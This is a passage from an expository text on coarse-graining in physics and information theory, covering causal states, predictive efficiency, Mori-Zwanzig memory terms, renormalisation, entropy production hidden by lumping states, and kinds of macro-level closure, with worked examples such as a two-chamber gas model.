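Most of those infinitely many distinctions are useless in practice. If the observer distinguishes only rain, the first dry day and any later dry day, the average uncertainty about tomorrow rises by about 0.0001 bits. Observers also have to estimate the probabilities from data, and they would need tens of thousands of dry spells to tell the odds after three dry days from the odds after four. Two pasts belong to the same causal state only if they lead to identical forecasts, so even a tiny difference separates them, and an almost trivial process can look complex.

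The infinity also arises in systems other than Oz. A standard example is a machine with two hidden states, A and B. In A it always displays 0, then stays in A or moves to B with equal odds. In B it either displays 0 and stays, or displays 1 and returns to A, with equal odds. An observer who sees a 1 knows that the machine is now in A. If n zeros follow, the chance that it is still in A is 1/(n + 1), so each run length gives a different forecast. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) puts the complexity of the record at about 2.71 bits, compared with 1 bit for the machine that produces it.

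The machine's two states are a more compact description, but an observer who sees only the display can't use them to predict. Knowing the hidden state would leave an average of 0.5 bits of uncertainty about the next symbol, while the observer has about 0.68 bits. Marzen and Crutchfield warn that calculating uncertainty from hidden states makes a process look more predictable than it is.

According to *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020), there are normally infinitely many causal states when the hidden state and the observed symbol don't together determine the next hidden state. Some small machines produce records with so many causal states that even an infinite numbered list couldn't include them all. Each causal state corresponds to a different probability distribution over the hidden states, just as each length of dry spell in Oz corresponds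 to a different x.

### Instruments and dynamics compared

Shalizi and Moore apply causal states to physics by translating each history of observations into the set of microstates that could have produced it. A series of readings leaves fewer possible microstates than a single reading. For the particle that moves at constant velocity, one reading doesn't determine the velocity, but two consecutive readings do. Grouping the histories that give the same forecasts then produces a causal partition of the microstates, which one can compare with the instrument's partition.

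Causal states may coincide with the observed macrostates. In Shalizi and Moore's example, an observer records the pressure, volume and temperature of an ideal gas near equilibrium. Earlier readings add nothing to the forecast, and any difference between present readings changes it. They conclude that no forecast of these variables can be better than one based on their present values. That is true of forecasts made from the record. But causal states reflect only what the record's past can reveal, so microstates that share a causal state can still have different futures, as the merged states of the exactly lumpable chain do.

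When the present readings leave out something needed for prediction, the causal partition is finer than the observational one. A ferromagnet, for example, shows *hysteresis*, meaning that its response to a magnetic field depends on the fields applied earlier. An experimenter who records only the applied field needs its history to predict the response, but recording the present magnetisation as well removes that need.

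Shalizi and Moore prove that some extra variable can always fill such a gap in principle, and usually many can. For the moving particle, either the velocity or the previous position works. For a gas of known pressure and volume, either the temperature or the number of molecules does. The smallest variables that complete a description all add the same amount of information to the original readings, so the choice between them is a matter of convenience. There may be no instrument that measures any of them, in which case the observer has to keep using past readings.

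Spin glasses, a class of disordered magnets, look like a counterexample. Some pairs of their spins tend to align and others tend to oppose each other, so no arrangement satisfies every pair. Many arrangements are stable against small changes, and energy barriers of very different heights separate them. The time to cross a barrier grows exponentially with its height, so a spin glass's response to an oscillating field can vary with frequency across sixteen orders of magnitude. The slowest changes can take geological time, so it may seem that no present measurement could substitute for such a long memory.

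Shalizi and Moore reply that the macro-level variables should be the probabilities of the material being in each of the stable arrangements it can reach. Probability moves slowly from one arrangement to another, and predicting this movement requires only the present distribution. This restores the Markov property, but the number of probabilities is enormous, and they describe a large collection of similar samples better than a single sample.

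Some of the distinctions an instrument records may also make no difference to prediction, and then the causal partition is coarser than the instrument's. In the liquid-crystal example, the distinction between opposite arrows has no physical meaning. A variable can also be redundant once others are known, and even a meaningful variable can stop being useful for prediction if too much time passes between readings. If the pressure and internal energy of a litre of ideal gas at standard temperature are measured once a year, the molecules mix so thoroughly between readings that one year's values don't help predict the next year's, and all histories fall into a single causal state. Measurements of the same gas every millisecond would reveal several causal states. The causal partition thus depends on the interval between observations as well as on the choice of variables.

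The remaining possibility is that neither partition refines the other. Shalizi and Moore list it but give no physical case, though one is easy to construct. Suppose an instrument records the moving particle's position and the result of a coin toss. Its readings distinguish heads from tails, which makes no difference to the causal state, but they don't distinguish leftward from rightward motion, which belong to different causal states.

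### Argon and a definition of emergence

A description can be complete in this sense and still be useless. The microstate of a gas is its own causal state, but nobody could work with it. The same difficulty arises with cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all update by the same local rule. Anyone who simulates one knows the microstate and the dynamics exactly, without having to measure anything, but may still be unable to say what the pattern will do. Researchers make progress by discarding most of the detail and following larger structures such as vortices.

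To compare levels, Shalizi and Moore use *predictive efficiency*, the ratio E/C, which they take from A. Jay Palmer. It is the share of the information in the causal state that helps to predict the future. The energy of the cubic centimetre of argon has an entropy of 33.3 bits. Subtracting the 4.4 bits of uncertainty after a millisecond leaves 28.9 bits of predictive information, so the efficiency is 0.87. For the microstate they use a step of one nanosecond, and half of the information in it helps to predict the next microstate, so the efficiency is 0.5. Shalizi's thesis, *Causal Architecture, Complexity, and Self-Organization in Time Series and Cellular Automata*, has a longer version of the calculation.

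The time steps differ by a factor of a million, and Shalizi and Moore acknowledge that this favours the microstate. Over a nanosecond, the efficiency for the energy would be almost one, and over a millisecond, the efficiency for the microstate would be almost zero. The energy therefore has the higher efficiency at either step, but the figure of 0.87 depends on the step chosen and on how finely the experimenter records the energy. Doubling the resolution would add about one bit to both the entropy and the uncertainty per step, lowering the efficiency to 28.9/34.3, or 0.84.

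Shalizi and Moore say that one set of variables *emerges* from another if the first is a coarse-graining of the second and has higher predictive efficiency. Both sets must be their own causal states. By this definition, thermodynamics emerges from the mechanics of molecules. Crutchfield calls the opposite case, in which coarse-graining lowers the efficiency, "submergence".

In Oz, the efficiency is 0.08 for the full weather and 0.10 for "bad or nice", so the broader description emerges from the finer one. "Wet or dry" doesn't qualify, because its two values are not its causal states. But a variable can meet the definition without being important, because efficiency only measures how much can be predicted relative to the information required. If someone records the weather together with the position of a clock's hands, the clock alone emerges from the pair, since its future is perfectly predictable.

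Shalizi, who calls himself a reductionist, says in his notes *Emergent Properties* that the definition makes precise only the weakest sense of "emergence", in which a whole has properties that its parts lack. The definition doesn't imply that anything new at the macro level can't be explained by the micro level.

### Are the categories objective?

Physicists have long disagreed about whether entropy and macrostates are objective or depend on the observer. E. T. Jaynes held that entropy measures a person's ignorance of the molecular state. Shalizi and Moore object that, on this view, an ice cube would melt because someone lost enough information about its molecules. But if macrostates were purely objective, there should be one correct level of description, yet several well-tested theories describe the same fluid at different levels.

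Shalizi and Moore conclude that macrostates are both subjective and objective. The observer chooses what to measure and what to predict, within the limits of the available instruments. Given those choices, the dynamics determines the causal states. In Oz, a person can choose to record rain or nice days, but can't make the wet-or-dry record have two causal states or make the length of a dry spell irrelevant.

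Robertson and Prunkl (2023), in *Is Thermodynamics Subjective?*, reach a similar position in a different way. They examine the arguments that thermodynamics is centred on human beings and find that these support only a weaker claim, that thermodynamics is relative to an agent's resources. Two agents with the same resources would then have no grounds to disagree about it.

The resources a description requires may also matter more than Shalizi and Moore allow. In *Some first principles of complex systems theory* (2007), Rossberg doubts that the means of observation usually determine a simplified description. Physicists introduced "phonons", units of vibration in a solid, long before anyone could observe them. Conversely, traffic models treat cars as indivisible, although anyone can see that they have parts. Rossberg credits Shalizi and Moore with one answer and proposes another, in which a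 description leaves out even available information to stay simple and require fewer resources. It keeps whatever a model can predict with a given amount of resources.

Unlike causal states, such descriptions are not unique, because different limits on memory favour different ones. But the wet-or-dry record shows that keeping every causal state can take a lot of memory. A forecaster with limited memory would stop after two or three states, with the exact number depending on the limit.

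### What the theory leaves unexplained

The claim that the dynamics fixes the answer also rests on an assumption about probability. Causal states are defined by the odds of different futures, but in a deterministic system each microstate has only one future. The odds come from a distribution over the microstates that the observer can't tell apart. Shalizi and Moore assume such a distribution is legitimate and say their approach doesn't explain why. They reject the common justification, choosing the distribution with the greatest entropy. They expect the explanation to come from how large systems mix their microstates, together with the assumption that the world didn't start in a very unusual condition.

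Shalizi and Moore also list three puzzles about the macro-level variables that physicists have found useful. One is that many of these variables are *extensive*, meaning they add up across the parts of a system, as energy and volume do, although the definition of a causal state doesn't require this. Shalizi and Moore suggest that sums over many nearly independent parts fluctuate in a regular way, which makes them easy to measure. There may be many other extensive variables that physicists ignore because they lack the Markov property.

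Another puzzle is that almost all good macro-level variables are derivatives of *thermodynamic potentials*, functions such as the free energy from which one can calculate a system's other properties. This may simply be because physicists kept only the potentials whose derivatives turned out to be useful.

Shalizi and Moore have no suggestion for the last puzzle, which is why some variables are useful in almost every system while others work in only a few. The average direction of the molecules matters in a liquid crystal, but there is no sense in measuring it in an antiferromagnet. Temperature, by contrast, is a good variable for almost everything, and it plays much the same role in systems whose microscopic physics has little in common. The theory can confirm, one system at a time, that temperature belongs in the description. As far as Shalizi and Moore know, nobody has explained why it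 belongs in the description of so many different systems.

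## What do physical descriptions lose when they leave variables out?

Computational mechanics starts from a record of observations and studies how the past helps predict the future. Physicists often start instead with equations for every variable, then remove the ones they don't want to follow. In the 1960s, Robert Zwanzig and Hazime Mori developed a way to do this without approximation. The resulting equation shows how the removed variables still affect the ones that remain.

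### Removing a variable exactly

Suppose two quantities influence each other:

dx/dt = −ax + by

dy/dt = cx − dy

Suppose the air in a house is x degrees warmer than outside, and the walls are y degrees warmer than outside. The air exchanges heat with the walls, and the walls lose heat to the outside. A thermometer in the room measures only x.

To remove y, solve the second equation as if the whole history of x were known:

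y(t) = y(0)e^(−dt) + c ∫₀ᵗ e^(−d(t−s)) x(s) ds

The walls' present temperature is what remains of their initial temperature, plus the effect of the air at each earlier moment s, which fades with the time since then. Putting this into the first equation gives

dx/dt = −ax(t) + bc ∫₀ᵗ e^(−d(t−s)) x(s) ds + be^(−dt) y(0).

The first term, the Markov term, uses only the present reading. The second, the memory term, weights each earlier reading by the *memory kernel*, which is bc·exp(−dt) for a reading of age t. The third, the noise term, depends on y(0), the initial value of the removed variable. This term is deterministic, but an observer who sees only the air doesn't know y(0) and has to treat the term as random. *Non-Markovian systems out of equilibrium* (2021) finds the same in a model of a particle surrounded by others, where all the noise after projection comes from not knowing the other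 particles' initial velocities.

*Understanding probability and irreversibility in the Mori-Zwanzig projection operator formalism* (te Vrugt, 2021) explains the general method, which treats every measurable quantity as a vector in one large space. The quantities to keep span a smaller space inside it, and a projection splits the motion into a part within the smaller space and a remainder. The same three terms appear, but the kernel is usually too hard to compute exactly for a realistic system.

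Mori's version of the projection is mathematically sound. For Zwanzig's version, *Generalised Langevin Dynamics* (2026) pointed out in April that nobody had shown that the equation for the part the projection removes has a unique solution. In July, *Mori-Zwanzig formalism* (2026) proved that weak solutions exist, meaning solutions that satisfy the equation when it is averaged against smooth test functions.

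*Generalised Langevin Dynamics* also warns that the "memory" term is a coupling to the removed variables and need not involve memory. For example, the position x and velocity y of a weight on a frictionless spring obey dx/dt = y and dy/dt = −x in suitable units. Removing y leaves an equation for x whose kernel is −1 at every age, so all earlier positions count equally. Yet the weight stores no record of those positions, and the integral only reconstructs the velocity that the description left out.

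### When the memory can be ignored

If y relaxes much faster than x changes, the kernel fades before x has moved appreciably. The earlier values x(s) in the integral are then almost equal to x(t), and the kernel's total weight is bc/d, so

dx/dt ≈ −(a − bc/d)x.

The noise term decays just as quickly. The approximation amounts to assuming that the walls are always at cx/d, the temperature they would settle at if the air temperature stayed constant.

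Let a and b both be 1 per hour, and let d be twice c, which means that the walls lose heat to the outside as readily as they exchange it with the air. The approximation is then dx/dt = −x/2, whatever the walls are made of. For a tent, whose walls hold little heat, d might be 100 per hour. For a stone house it might be 0.1. Suppose a heater has just warmed the air to 10 degrees above the outside and then switches off, while the walls are still at the outside temperature:

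| Hours later | Approximation | Tent | Stone house |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.065 | 6.050 | 3.806 |
| 10 | 0.067 | 0.069 | 0.325 |

The approximation is very accurate for the tent. In the stone house, the air first cools quickly towards the temperature of the cold walls, then slowly, because the walls release some of the heat they absorbed. The approximation therefore gives a temperature that is too high after one hour and too low after ten.

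In the stone house, the same starting air temperature can also lead to very different temperatures later. If the walls had also started at 10 degrees above the outside, the air would still be at 9.8 degrees after an hour instead of 3.8. In the tent, the same change would only raise the result from 6.05 to 6.11. So "air at 10 degrees above the outside" is a good dynamical category for a tent and a poor one for a stone house, although the thermometer works equally well in both. Spin glasses and materials with hysteresis are harder cases of the same problem, because their hidden variables relax very slowly.

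As with the moving particle, one more variable supplies the missing information. It can be either the temperature of the walls or the rate at which the air cools, since y = (dx/dt + ax)/b.

When physicists apply the method to molecules, dropping the memory also helps make the equation for the kept variables irreversible. The equations of motion for molecules work equally well with time reversed, and so does the exact equation for the kept variables. Robertson (2018), in *Asymmetry, Abstraction, and Autonomy*, sets out the two assumptions that lead to the irreversible version. One is that the discarded part of the probability distribution is zero at the start, which removes the noise term. The other is that the kernel fades before the kept variables change much. Neither assumption can hold forever. An isolated system eventually returns close to its initial state, so the kernel must grow again,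 and the irreversible equation is valid only for times much shorter than the system takes to return.

### Which details fade at large scales

*Renormalisation*, which Leo Kadanoff and Kenneth Wilson developed in the 1960s and 1970s, is a method for finding which details stop mattering over large distances. For example, physicists can model a magnet as a grid of spins that each point up or down. They replace each small block of spins with a single spin, work out which interactions between blocks would give the same large-scale behaviour, shrink the grid back to its original spacing, and repeat. Some parameters of the interactions get smaller with every round. Physicists call these irrelevant, because the details they describe make less and less difference, and call the parameters that grow relevant.

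The simplest example of the procedure is a random walk whose steps are independent and average zero. Each round merges the steps in pairs and divides each sum by √2 to keep the variance the same. This divides the skewness, a measure of lopsidedness, by √2 and halves the excess kurtosis, a measure of how common extreme steps are. After ten rounds, each merged step contains 1,024 original ones, and the skewness is 1/32 of what it was. With more rounds, every detail of the original steps except the variance fades, and the distribution approaches a bell curve.

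Something similar explains why very different materials behave alike near a *critical point*, such as the temperature T_c above which a liquid and its vapour are no longer distinct. Just below T_c, the difference between the liquid and vapour densities is proportional to (T_c − T)^0.326. The exponent doesn't depend on molecular details, so it is the same for water and carbon dioxide, and for the magnetisation of magnets whose spins can point only along one axis. Molecular details do determine T_c, which is 374 °C for water and 31 °C for carbon dioxide.

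Renormalisation doesn't justify every way of averaging. If a random walk's steps are so often huge that their variance is infinite, merging them doesn't produce a bell curve. An average also has to suit the type of order in the material. In an antiferromagnet, neighbouring spins point in opposite directions, so the average over a large block is close to zero whether the spins are ordered or not. Reversing the sign of every other spin before averaging still reduces the block to one number, but makes the two cases easy to tell apart.

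Removing every other spin from a square grid gives the remaining spins new interactions, between more distant pairs and among groups of four. Physicists have to show that neglecting these interactions is safe, just as dropping the memory term requires showing that the kernel fades quickly.

### Dissipation that lumping hides

Merging states in a description makes forecasts worse, and it can also make an active system look as if it were at rest. A living cell or a running motor, for example, constantly uses fuel and produces entropy, but a coarse record may not show this.

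Suppose a system moves around a ring of three states, A, B and C, at rate 2 clockwise and 1 anticlockwise. It spends a third of its time in each, so between neighbouring states there are on average 2/3 clockwise jumps and 1/3 anticlockwise jumps per unit of time. With Boltzmann's constant set to 1, the rate of entropy production is

σ = Σ (J₊ − J₋) ln(J₊/J₋),

where J₊ and J₋ are the two flows between a pair of states, and the sum covers all the pairs. Each pair contributes (1/3) ln 2, so the total is ln 2, or about 0.69.

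If we merge B and C, the flow from A into the merged state is 2/3 + 1/3 = 1, and the flow back is also 1. The net current is zero, as it must be for any two-state record in a steady state. The timing of the jumps reveals no direction either, because the record has the same statistics when played backwards.

*Stochastic thermodynamics under coarse-graining* (Esposito, 2011) splits the total entropy production into three parts: one from net flows between macrostates, one from movement within them, and one from the different routes the system can take between the same two macrostates. In the ring, these are 0, 0.23 and 0.46. None of the parts can be negative, so leaving any of them out can only lead to an underestimate. If the hidden states relax quickly and reach equilibrium with the same surroundings, the last two parts vanish, and the full thermodynamic theory holds at the macro level.

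Fast hidden states don't always reach equilibrium. Esposito models two quantum dots, tiny traps that hold at most one electron each. Separate voltages drive electrons through the two dots. Electrons enter and leave one dot several times faster than the other, and an observer records only the slow dot. Raising the voltage across the fast dot increases the hidden entropy production but hardly changes the part the observer can calculate.

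The ring does leave one clue in the two-state record. *Estimating entropy production from waiting time distributions* (2021) derives a condition on how long a system at equilibrium stays in a merged state. The distribution of waiting times must be a sum of decaying exponentials with no negative weights. For the merged state in the ring it is

1.73e^(−1.59t) − 0.39e^(−4.41t),

and the negative weight rules out equilibrium. At equilibrium, the system enters a group through each member as often as it leaves through it. In the ring it usually enters through B and leaves through C, so very short stays are too rare.

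Records with more states can contain more evidence of entropy production. In *Inferring broken detailed balance in the absence of observable currents*, Martínez, Bisker and colleagues (2018) estimate entropy production by comparing how probable a record is forwards and backwards, including its waiting times. They simulated a four-state network in which the observer can't tell two of the states apart, and applied a force that stopped the visible current. Earlier estimates drop to zero when that current stops, but theirs stayed positive. With more than 100,000 jumps, their estimate came within 20% of its exact value.

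They also modelled a molecular motor that burns the fuel molecule ATP while a load holds it in place. The observer sees the motor's position but not its internal state. Without a chemical drive, the waiting times between two upward steps and between two downward steps have the same distribution. With a drive, the distributions differ, so the observer can tell from the timing that the motor is using fuel even though it makes no net progress.

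The main formula in that work fails as a test for dissipation. Hartich and Godec (2021), in *Comment on "Inferring broken detailed balance in the absence of observable currents"*, construct a motor that moves in two dimensions at equilibrium. Steps along one axis pass through a hidden intermediate state, while steps along the other are instantaneous. The waiting times therefore depend on the direction of the next step, and the formula wrongly gives a positive entropy production. In the record, time in the hidden state counts as time at the position the motor has just left. If the motion ran backwards, the same time would count towards the position at the other end of the step.

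Hartich and Godec accept the variant of the formula that Martínez and colleagues used in their two examples, which also takes the previous step into account. *Universal bounds on entropy production from fluctuating coarse-grained trajectories* (2025) gives a general condition for a valid lower bound: coarse-graining a reversed trajectory must give the same result as reversing the coarse-grained one. Merging states meets this condition, and so does recording only some of the transitions, if the observer can also see the reverse of each. The two-state record of the ring also meets it, but its lower bound is zero, which is correct and uninformative.

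Leaving out variables can hide much of a system's entropy production even when the hidden processes are far faster than the visible ones. *Violation of Local Detailed Balance Despite a Clear Time-Scale Separation* (Hartich and Godec, 2021) shows this in a model of F1-ATPase, a rotary motor in cells. The full model has six rotational states. Binding ATP turns the motor by 90 degrees, and releasing the breakdown products turns it by another 30. Hartich and Godec merged the states in pairs, leaving three. Under conditions like those in a cell, where each ATP supplies about 20 times the thermal energy, the hidden jumps were about 140 times faster than the visible ones, and the three-state record was almost Markov. Yet it accounted for only half of the entropy production. At 40 times the thermal energy, which is more than is physically realistic, it accounted for 75%.

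The missing half comes from rare events in which the motor steps forward and then straight back before its hidden states have settled. These events make backward steps look more common than they should. Since entropy production depends on the logarithm of the ratio between forward and backward rates, a tiny change in a tiny rate has a large effect. Hartich and Godec recover the full amount with *milestoning*, which picks three of the positions and counts the motor as being at the last one it reached until it reaches another. Both records have three states, but they treat the moments in between differently.

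More recent results show that estimates of entropy production depend strongly on how the system is described. In *Random Coarse-Graining with Applications to Measuring Irreversibility* (2025), the true entropy production per particle stays roughly constant as a system grows, but the per-particle estimate from a coarse record falls. In *Entropy production reveals hidden dynamical constraints rather than stochastic disorder* (2026), an estimate for motion in a two-dimensional region rises from 0.83 to 8.76 when the grid is refined from 24 to 48 bins. With 24 bins, shortening the time step from 0.04 to 0.01 lowers the estimate from 0.83 to 0.12. Because these estimates depend on the grid and time step as well as the system, they should be reported with both settings.

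### Ignorance or autonomy?

Philosophers disagree about what justifies physicists in discarding detail. The dispute goes back to an image from J. Willard Gibbs, in which a drop of ink in water stretches into ever finer threads. The ink's volume never changes, but the whole glass comes to look pale blue. Similarly, the exact entropy of a probability distribution over microstates stays constant, while the entropy of a blurred version can rise.

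The usual defence of coarse-graining is that no instrument could detect the threads it blurs. One objection is that this makes the rise in entropy an illusion, or a fact about people, since a good enough microscope would make it disappear. Michael Redhead called coarse-graining "one of the most deceitful artifices" he had met in theoretical physics.

Robertson argues that these objections apply to the defence based on limited precision, not to coarse-graining itself. Limited precision isn't a sufficient reason for choosing a description, because the quantities people can observe may not be enough to predict how those quantities will change, as with the air in the stone house. It isn't necessary either, because physicists derive such equations without looking up the resolution of their instruments, and better microscopes are unlikely to change which variables they keep.

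Her alternative is *autonomy*, which justifies a coarse-graining if the kept variables evolve without depending on the discarded details. The average position of everyone in Cambridge is well defined, but it's useless if the only way to predict it is to follow each person and average again. An autonomous description gives the same answer whether one discards detail at every step or only once, after the exact dynamics has run. *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* (2014) calls this agreement between levels "meshing". Because the irreversibility appears even when detail is discarded only once, it isn't a product of discarding detail repeatedly.

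Coarse-graining can fail, as it does in the spin-echo experiment. Atomic spins in a magnetic field drift out of step until their combined signal disappears, and a radio pulse then brings them back into step and restores the signal. The coarse-grained description leaves out the correlations that make this possible. Some critics take the experiment to refute coarse-graining in general. Robertson replies that the discarded details matter in this case, so nobody should expect the method to work. Her reply is fair, but it means that coarse-graining has to be justified separately for each system, and she gives no general reason why it works so often.

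*A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2008) raises the related difficulty that neither the limits of observation nor a gap between large and small scales explains why physicists should coarse-grain position and momentum but not energy. *Coarse grains* offers a partial answer by using differences in time scale to choose the groups. These groups mostly turn out to be regions of space, because particles tend to interact with others nearby.

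Te Vrugt accepts much of Robertson's account but thinks it is too strict and understates how useful her criterion is. Robertson says her criterion won't help physicists find new descriptions, but Te Vrugt replies that they already use it when they look for slow variables. These are typically conserved quantities and variables connected with a broken symmetry. For a crystal, they are density, momentum and certain slow vibrations.

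The criterion is too strict because some useful coarse-graining has nothing to do with autonomy. In a turbulent fluid, eddies of every size affect one another, so the large ones have no self-contained dynamics. Engineers who simulate wind farms still compute only the large eddies and represent the small ones with a rough model, sometimes with a Mori-Zwanzig memory term. They do this only because their computers are too slow to compute all the eddies. Te Vrugt considers this a good reason to use the approximation, but it gives no reason to think that large eddies are a natural level of description.

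Te Vrugt also separates the question of why we describe a system coarsely from the question of why its entropy rises, as does the earlier *The Five Problems of Irreversibility* (2020). People in the dispute tend to confuse the two. Blurring a distribution allows its entropy to rise but doesn't make it rise. The ink could in principle stay where it is, or contract. It spreads because of how ink and water behave, whatever our reason for describing them coarsely.

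Robertson's later paper *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn't physics matter more?* (2021) treats autonomy as a matter of degree. The F1-ATPase model suggests that autonomy also depends on which question is asked. The merged states predict the motor's next step almost perfectly without the hidden details, but those details account for half of its entropy production.

Knowledge may have a role even where the dynamics is autonomous. The Mori-Zwanzig method uses two probability distributions. Te Vrugt takes the first to be the system's actual quantum state, which is a physical fact, and the second to represent what an observer knows. Physicists construct the second from the averages of the variables they have kept, usually by choosing the distribution with the greatest entropy, as Jaynes proposed. On te Vrugt's reading, deriving the irreversible equation requires both distributions.

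## When is a macro-level description complete in itself?

Under Robertson's criterion, a description is autonomous if its variables evolve without depending on the details it leaves out. Rosas and colleagues make a similar idea exact for processes that move in discrete steps. They use software as a model for asking when a macro level in nature is self-contained. When a program computes c = a + b, the result depends on the values of a and b, but not on what individual electrons in the processor are doing.

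### Two machines for one record

Suppose two people want to predict the same macro-level record. One has only the record itself. The best model this person can build is the record's ε-machine, which groups macro-level pasts that give the same forecasts. The other also knows the micro-level past, but still wants to predict only the macro level. The best model is then the *υ-machine* (upsilon, for "underlying"), which puts two micro-level pasts x and x′ in the same state if

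P(macro future | x) = P(macro future | x′).

The υ-machine leaves out every micro-level difference that doesn't affect the macro level's future. It predicts that future at least as well as the ε-machine does, because the micro-level past determines the macro-level past.

In Oz, the full weather is the micro level and the wet-or-dry record is the macro level. The ε-machine has infinitely many states, but the υ-machine has only three: rain, nice and snow. Rain and nice are separate states because they give the same chance of rain tomorrow but different odds for the days after that. Despite having fewer states, the υ-machine leaves about 0.025 bits less uncertainty about whether it will rain tomorrow. If the macro level is instead the "bad or nice" record, both machines have the same two states.

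### Informational and causal closure

A macro-level record has *informational closure* if the micro-level past adds nothing to forecasts made from the record's own past:

I(micro past; macro future | macro past) = 0.

A macro-level description has *causal closure* if the states of its ε-machine and υ-machine match one to one. Every micro-level difference that affects the macro level's future then shows up in the macro-level record. Rosas and colleagues prove that causal closure is equivalent to informational closure, though it sounds stronger because two models might predict equally well with different states.

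Each macro-level past is compatible with many micro-level pasts, and its forecast is an average of theirs. If those forecasts differ, averaging them adds uncertainty. So if knowing the micro-level past removes no uncertainty, all the micro-level pasts compatible with a given macro-level past must give the same forecast. Two micro-level pasts then share a υ-state exactly when their macro-level pasts share a causal state, which is causal closure.

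Closure doesn't require the Markov property. In the lamp that repeats red, red, green, the present colour alone doesn't determine the next one. But the last two colours give as much information about future colours as the timer inside the lamp does, so the colour record has closure. Atay and colleagues use a stricter version that allows only the present macrostate, not the whole past, so it implies the Markov property. In a Markov chain that can get from any state to any other and has no fixed period, a grouping is strongly lumpable exactly when its record has both closure and the Markov property.

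### Computational closure

The micro level has an ε-machine too. A macro-level record has *computational closure* if each of its causal states is a group of the micro level's causal states. Merging states of the micro-level model then gives the macro-level model, without building a new one from data. "Bad or nice" has computational closure because one of its causal states combines rain and snow and the other is just nice. "Wet or dry" doesn't, because it has infinitely many causal states and the micro level has only three to group.

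If the macro level is a grouping of present microstates, informational closure implies computational closure. A micro-level causal state fixes the probability of every micro-level future, and so of every macro-level future, which is a set of micro-level ones. Each υ-state is therefore a group of micro-level causal states. Under informational closure, the macro level's causal states match the υ-states, so they are also groups of micro-level causal states.

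The implication can fail if the macro level combines several moments. Suppose a scoreboard shows the last two tosses of a fair coin. Knowing the earlier tosses doesn't help predict the scoreboard, so the scoreboard is informationally closed. But the coin has only one causal state, while the scoreboard needs two, because the latest toss will still be on display after the next one. Rosas and colleagues give a different example, a record that shows each observation one step late. Their example works only if the process is deterministic, because the current observation reveals the record's next entry.

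Computational closure does not imply the other two kinds. Rosas and colleagues show this with a four-state chain:

| Now | Next: 1 | Next: 2 | Next: 3 | Next: 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

States 1 and 2 form macrostate A, states 3 and 4 form macrostate B, and the chain is equally likely to start in any of the four. It behaves like a dealer who tosses a coin marked A and B once a minute and shows each result a minute late. In states 1 and 2 the dealer is showing A, and the hidden result is A in state 1 and B in state 2. States 3 and 4 are the same, except that the dealer is showing B.

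The audience sees a fair coin, which has one causal state. The full chain has two, because only the hidden result affects what comes next. Merging them gives the audience's single state, so the record has computational closure. But anyone who can see the hidden coin knows the next result. This removes one bit of uncertainty, so the record has neither informational nor causal closure.

Lumpability distinguishes the kinds of closure. It applies to groupings of causal states because causal states always form a Markov chain. Rosas and colleagues prove that a weakly lumpable grouping gives a macro level computational closure. A strongly lumpable grouping also gives it informational and causal closure, provided that the causal states can all reach one another and have no fixed period. The exactly lumpable chain whose states 2 and 3 gave different forecasts has only computational closure. Since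 weak lumpability depends on the starting distribution, a small disturbance to that distribution can destroy computational closure, but not the other two kinds.

These results apply to the record of the merged causal states, not to every record with the same ε-machine. For example, merging the dealer's two causal states into one is strongly lumpable, as merging all states always is, but what the audience sees still lacks informational closure. Searching for lumpable groupings of causal states can therefore find closed levels, but it can't show that a record chosen beforehand is closed.

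### A gas in two chambers

The Ehrenfest model describes n gas molecules in two connected chambers. At each step, one randomly chosen molecule moves to the other chamber with probability q. A microstate gives the chamber of every molecule, so there are 2ⁿ microstates. The macrostate is z, the number of molecules in the left chamber.

The number z falls by one if the chosen molecule is on the left and moves, which has probability qz/n. It rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n and stays the same with probability 1 − q. With four molecules and q = 1/2, this gives:

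| Molecules on the left now | One fewer | Same | One more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

None of these odds depends on which molecules are on the left, so the grouping is strongly lumpable and z has all three kinds of closure. The ε-machine and the υ-machine each have five states, one for each value of z, while the micro level has 16. With 40 molecules, each machine would have 41 states and the micro level about a trillion, so simulating only z takes far less computation and loses no accuracy.

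Closure also lets us split up the information that passes from one step to the next. In the long run, the present microstate of the four molecules gives 2 bits of information about the next one. The present value of z gives 0.64 bits about the next value of z. The other 1.36 bits are about which molecules are where, and they don't affect later values of z. Someone who wanted to control the number of molecules on the left could choose z and leave the rest to chance.

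The result depends on the molecules being interchangeable. Suppose one of the four is twice as likely to be chosen as each of the others. When only one molecule is on the left, it leaves with probability 1/5 if it is the more likely one and 1/10 otherwise, so the count is no longer closed.

Closed levels can nest inside one another. Rosas and colleagues describe a random walker on a network with several communities. Links within communities all have one strength, and links between communities all have another, much weaker one. The walker is therefore equally likely to leave its community from any location in it, unlike the fly in the house, which could leave a room only from near the door. This makes the walker's community a closed level. If two communities have 10 locations and three have 20, the size of the walker's community is a higher closed level.

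A macro-level description can be complete even when the parts aren't interchangeable. A Hopfield network is a simple model of memory in which the connections between neurons store a set of patterns. Rosas and colleagues describe its activity by its overlap with each stored pattern. The overlaps determine the input to every neuron, so they give the odds for each neuron's next state and thus for the next overlaps. In a network of 1,000 neurons that stores five patterns, five numbers are enough to give these odds. The odds are exact only if each neuron has a connection to itself. Standard Hopfield networks leave out these connections, so their overlaps generally give only approximate odds.

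### Trivial closure

A quantity that never changes always has informational closure, because its own past predicts it perfectly. Two cellular automata show that such quantities can still differ in an important way. Each consists of a ring of cells with the value 0 or 1, and the sums below are even (0) or odd (1):

Rule 150: new xₖ = xₖ₋₁ + xₖ + xₖ₊₁ (mod 2)

Rule 60: new xₖ = xₖ + xₖ₊₁ (mod 2)

The macro level is the parity of the whole ring, meaning whether the number of 1s is even or odd. Under rule 150, each old cell contributes to three new ones, so the parity never changes. For example, 1000 becomes 1101. Under rule 60, each old cell contributes to two new ones, so the number of 1s is even from the first step onwards, whatever the starting pattern. For example, 1000 becomes 1100.

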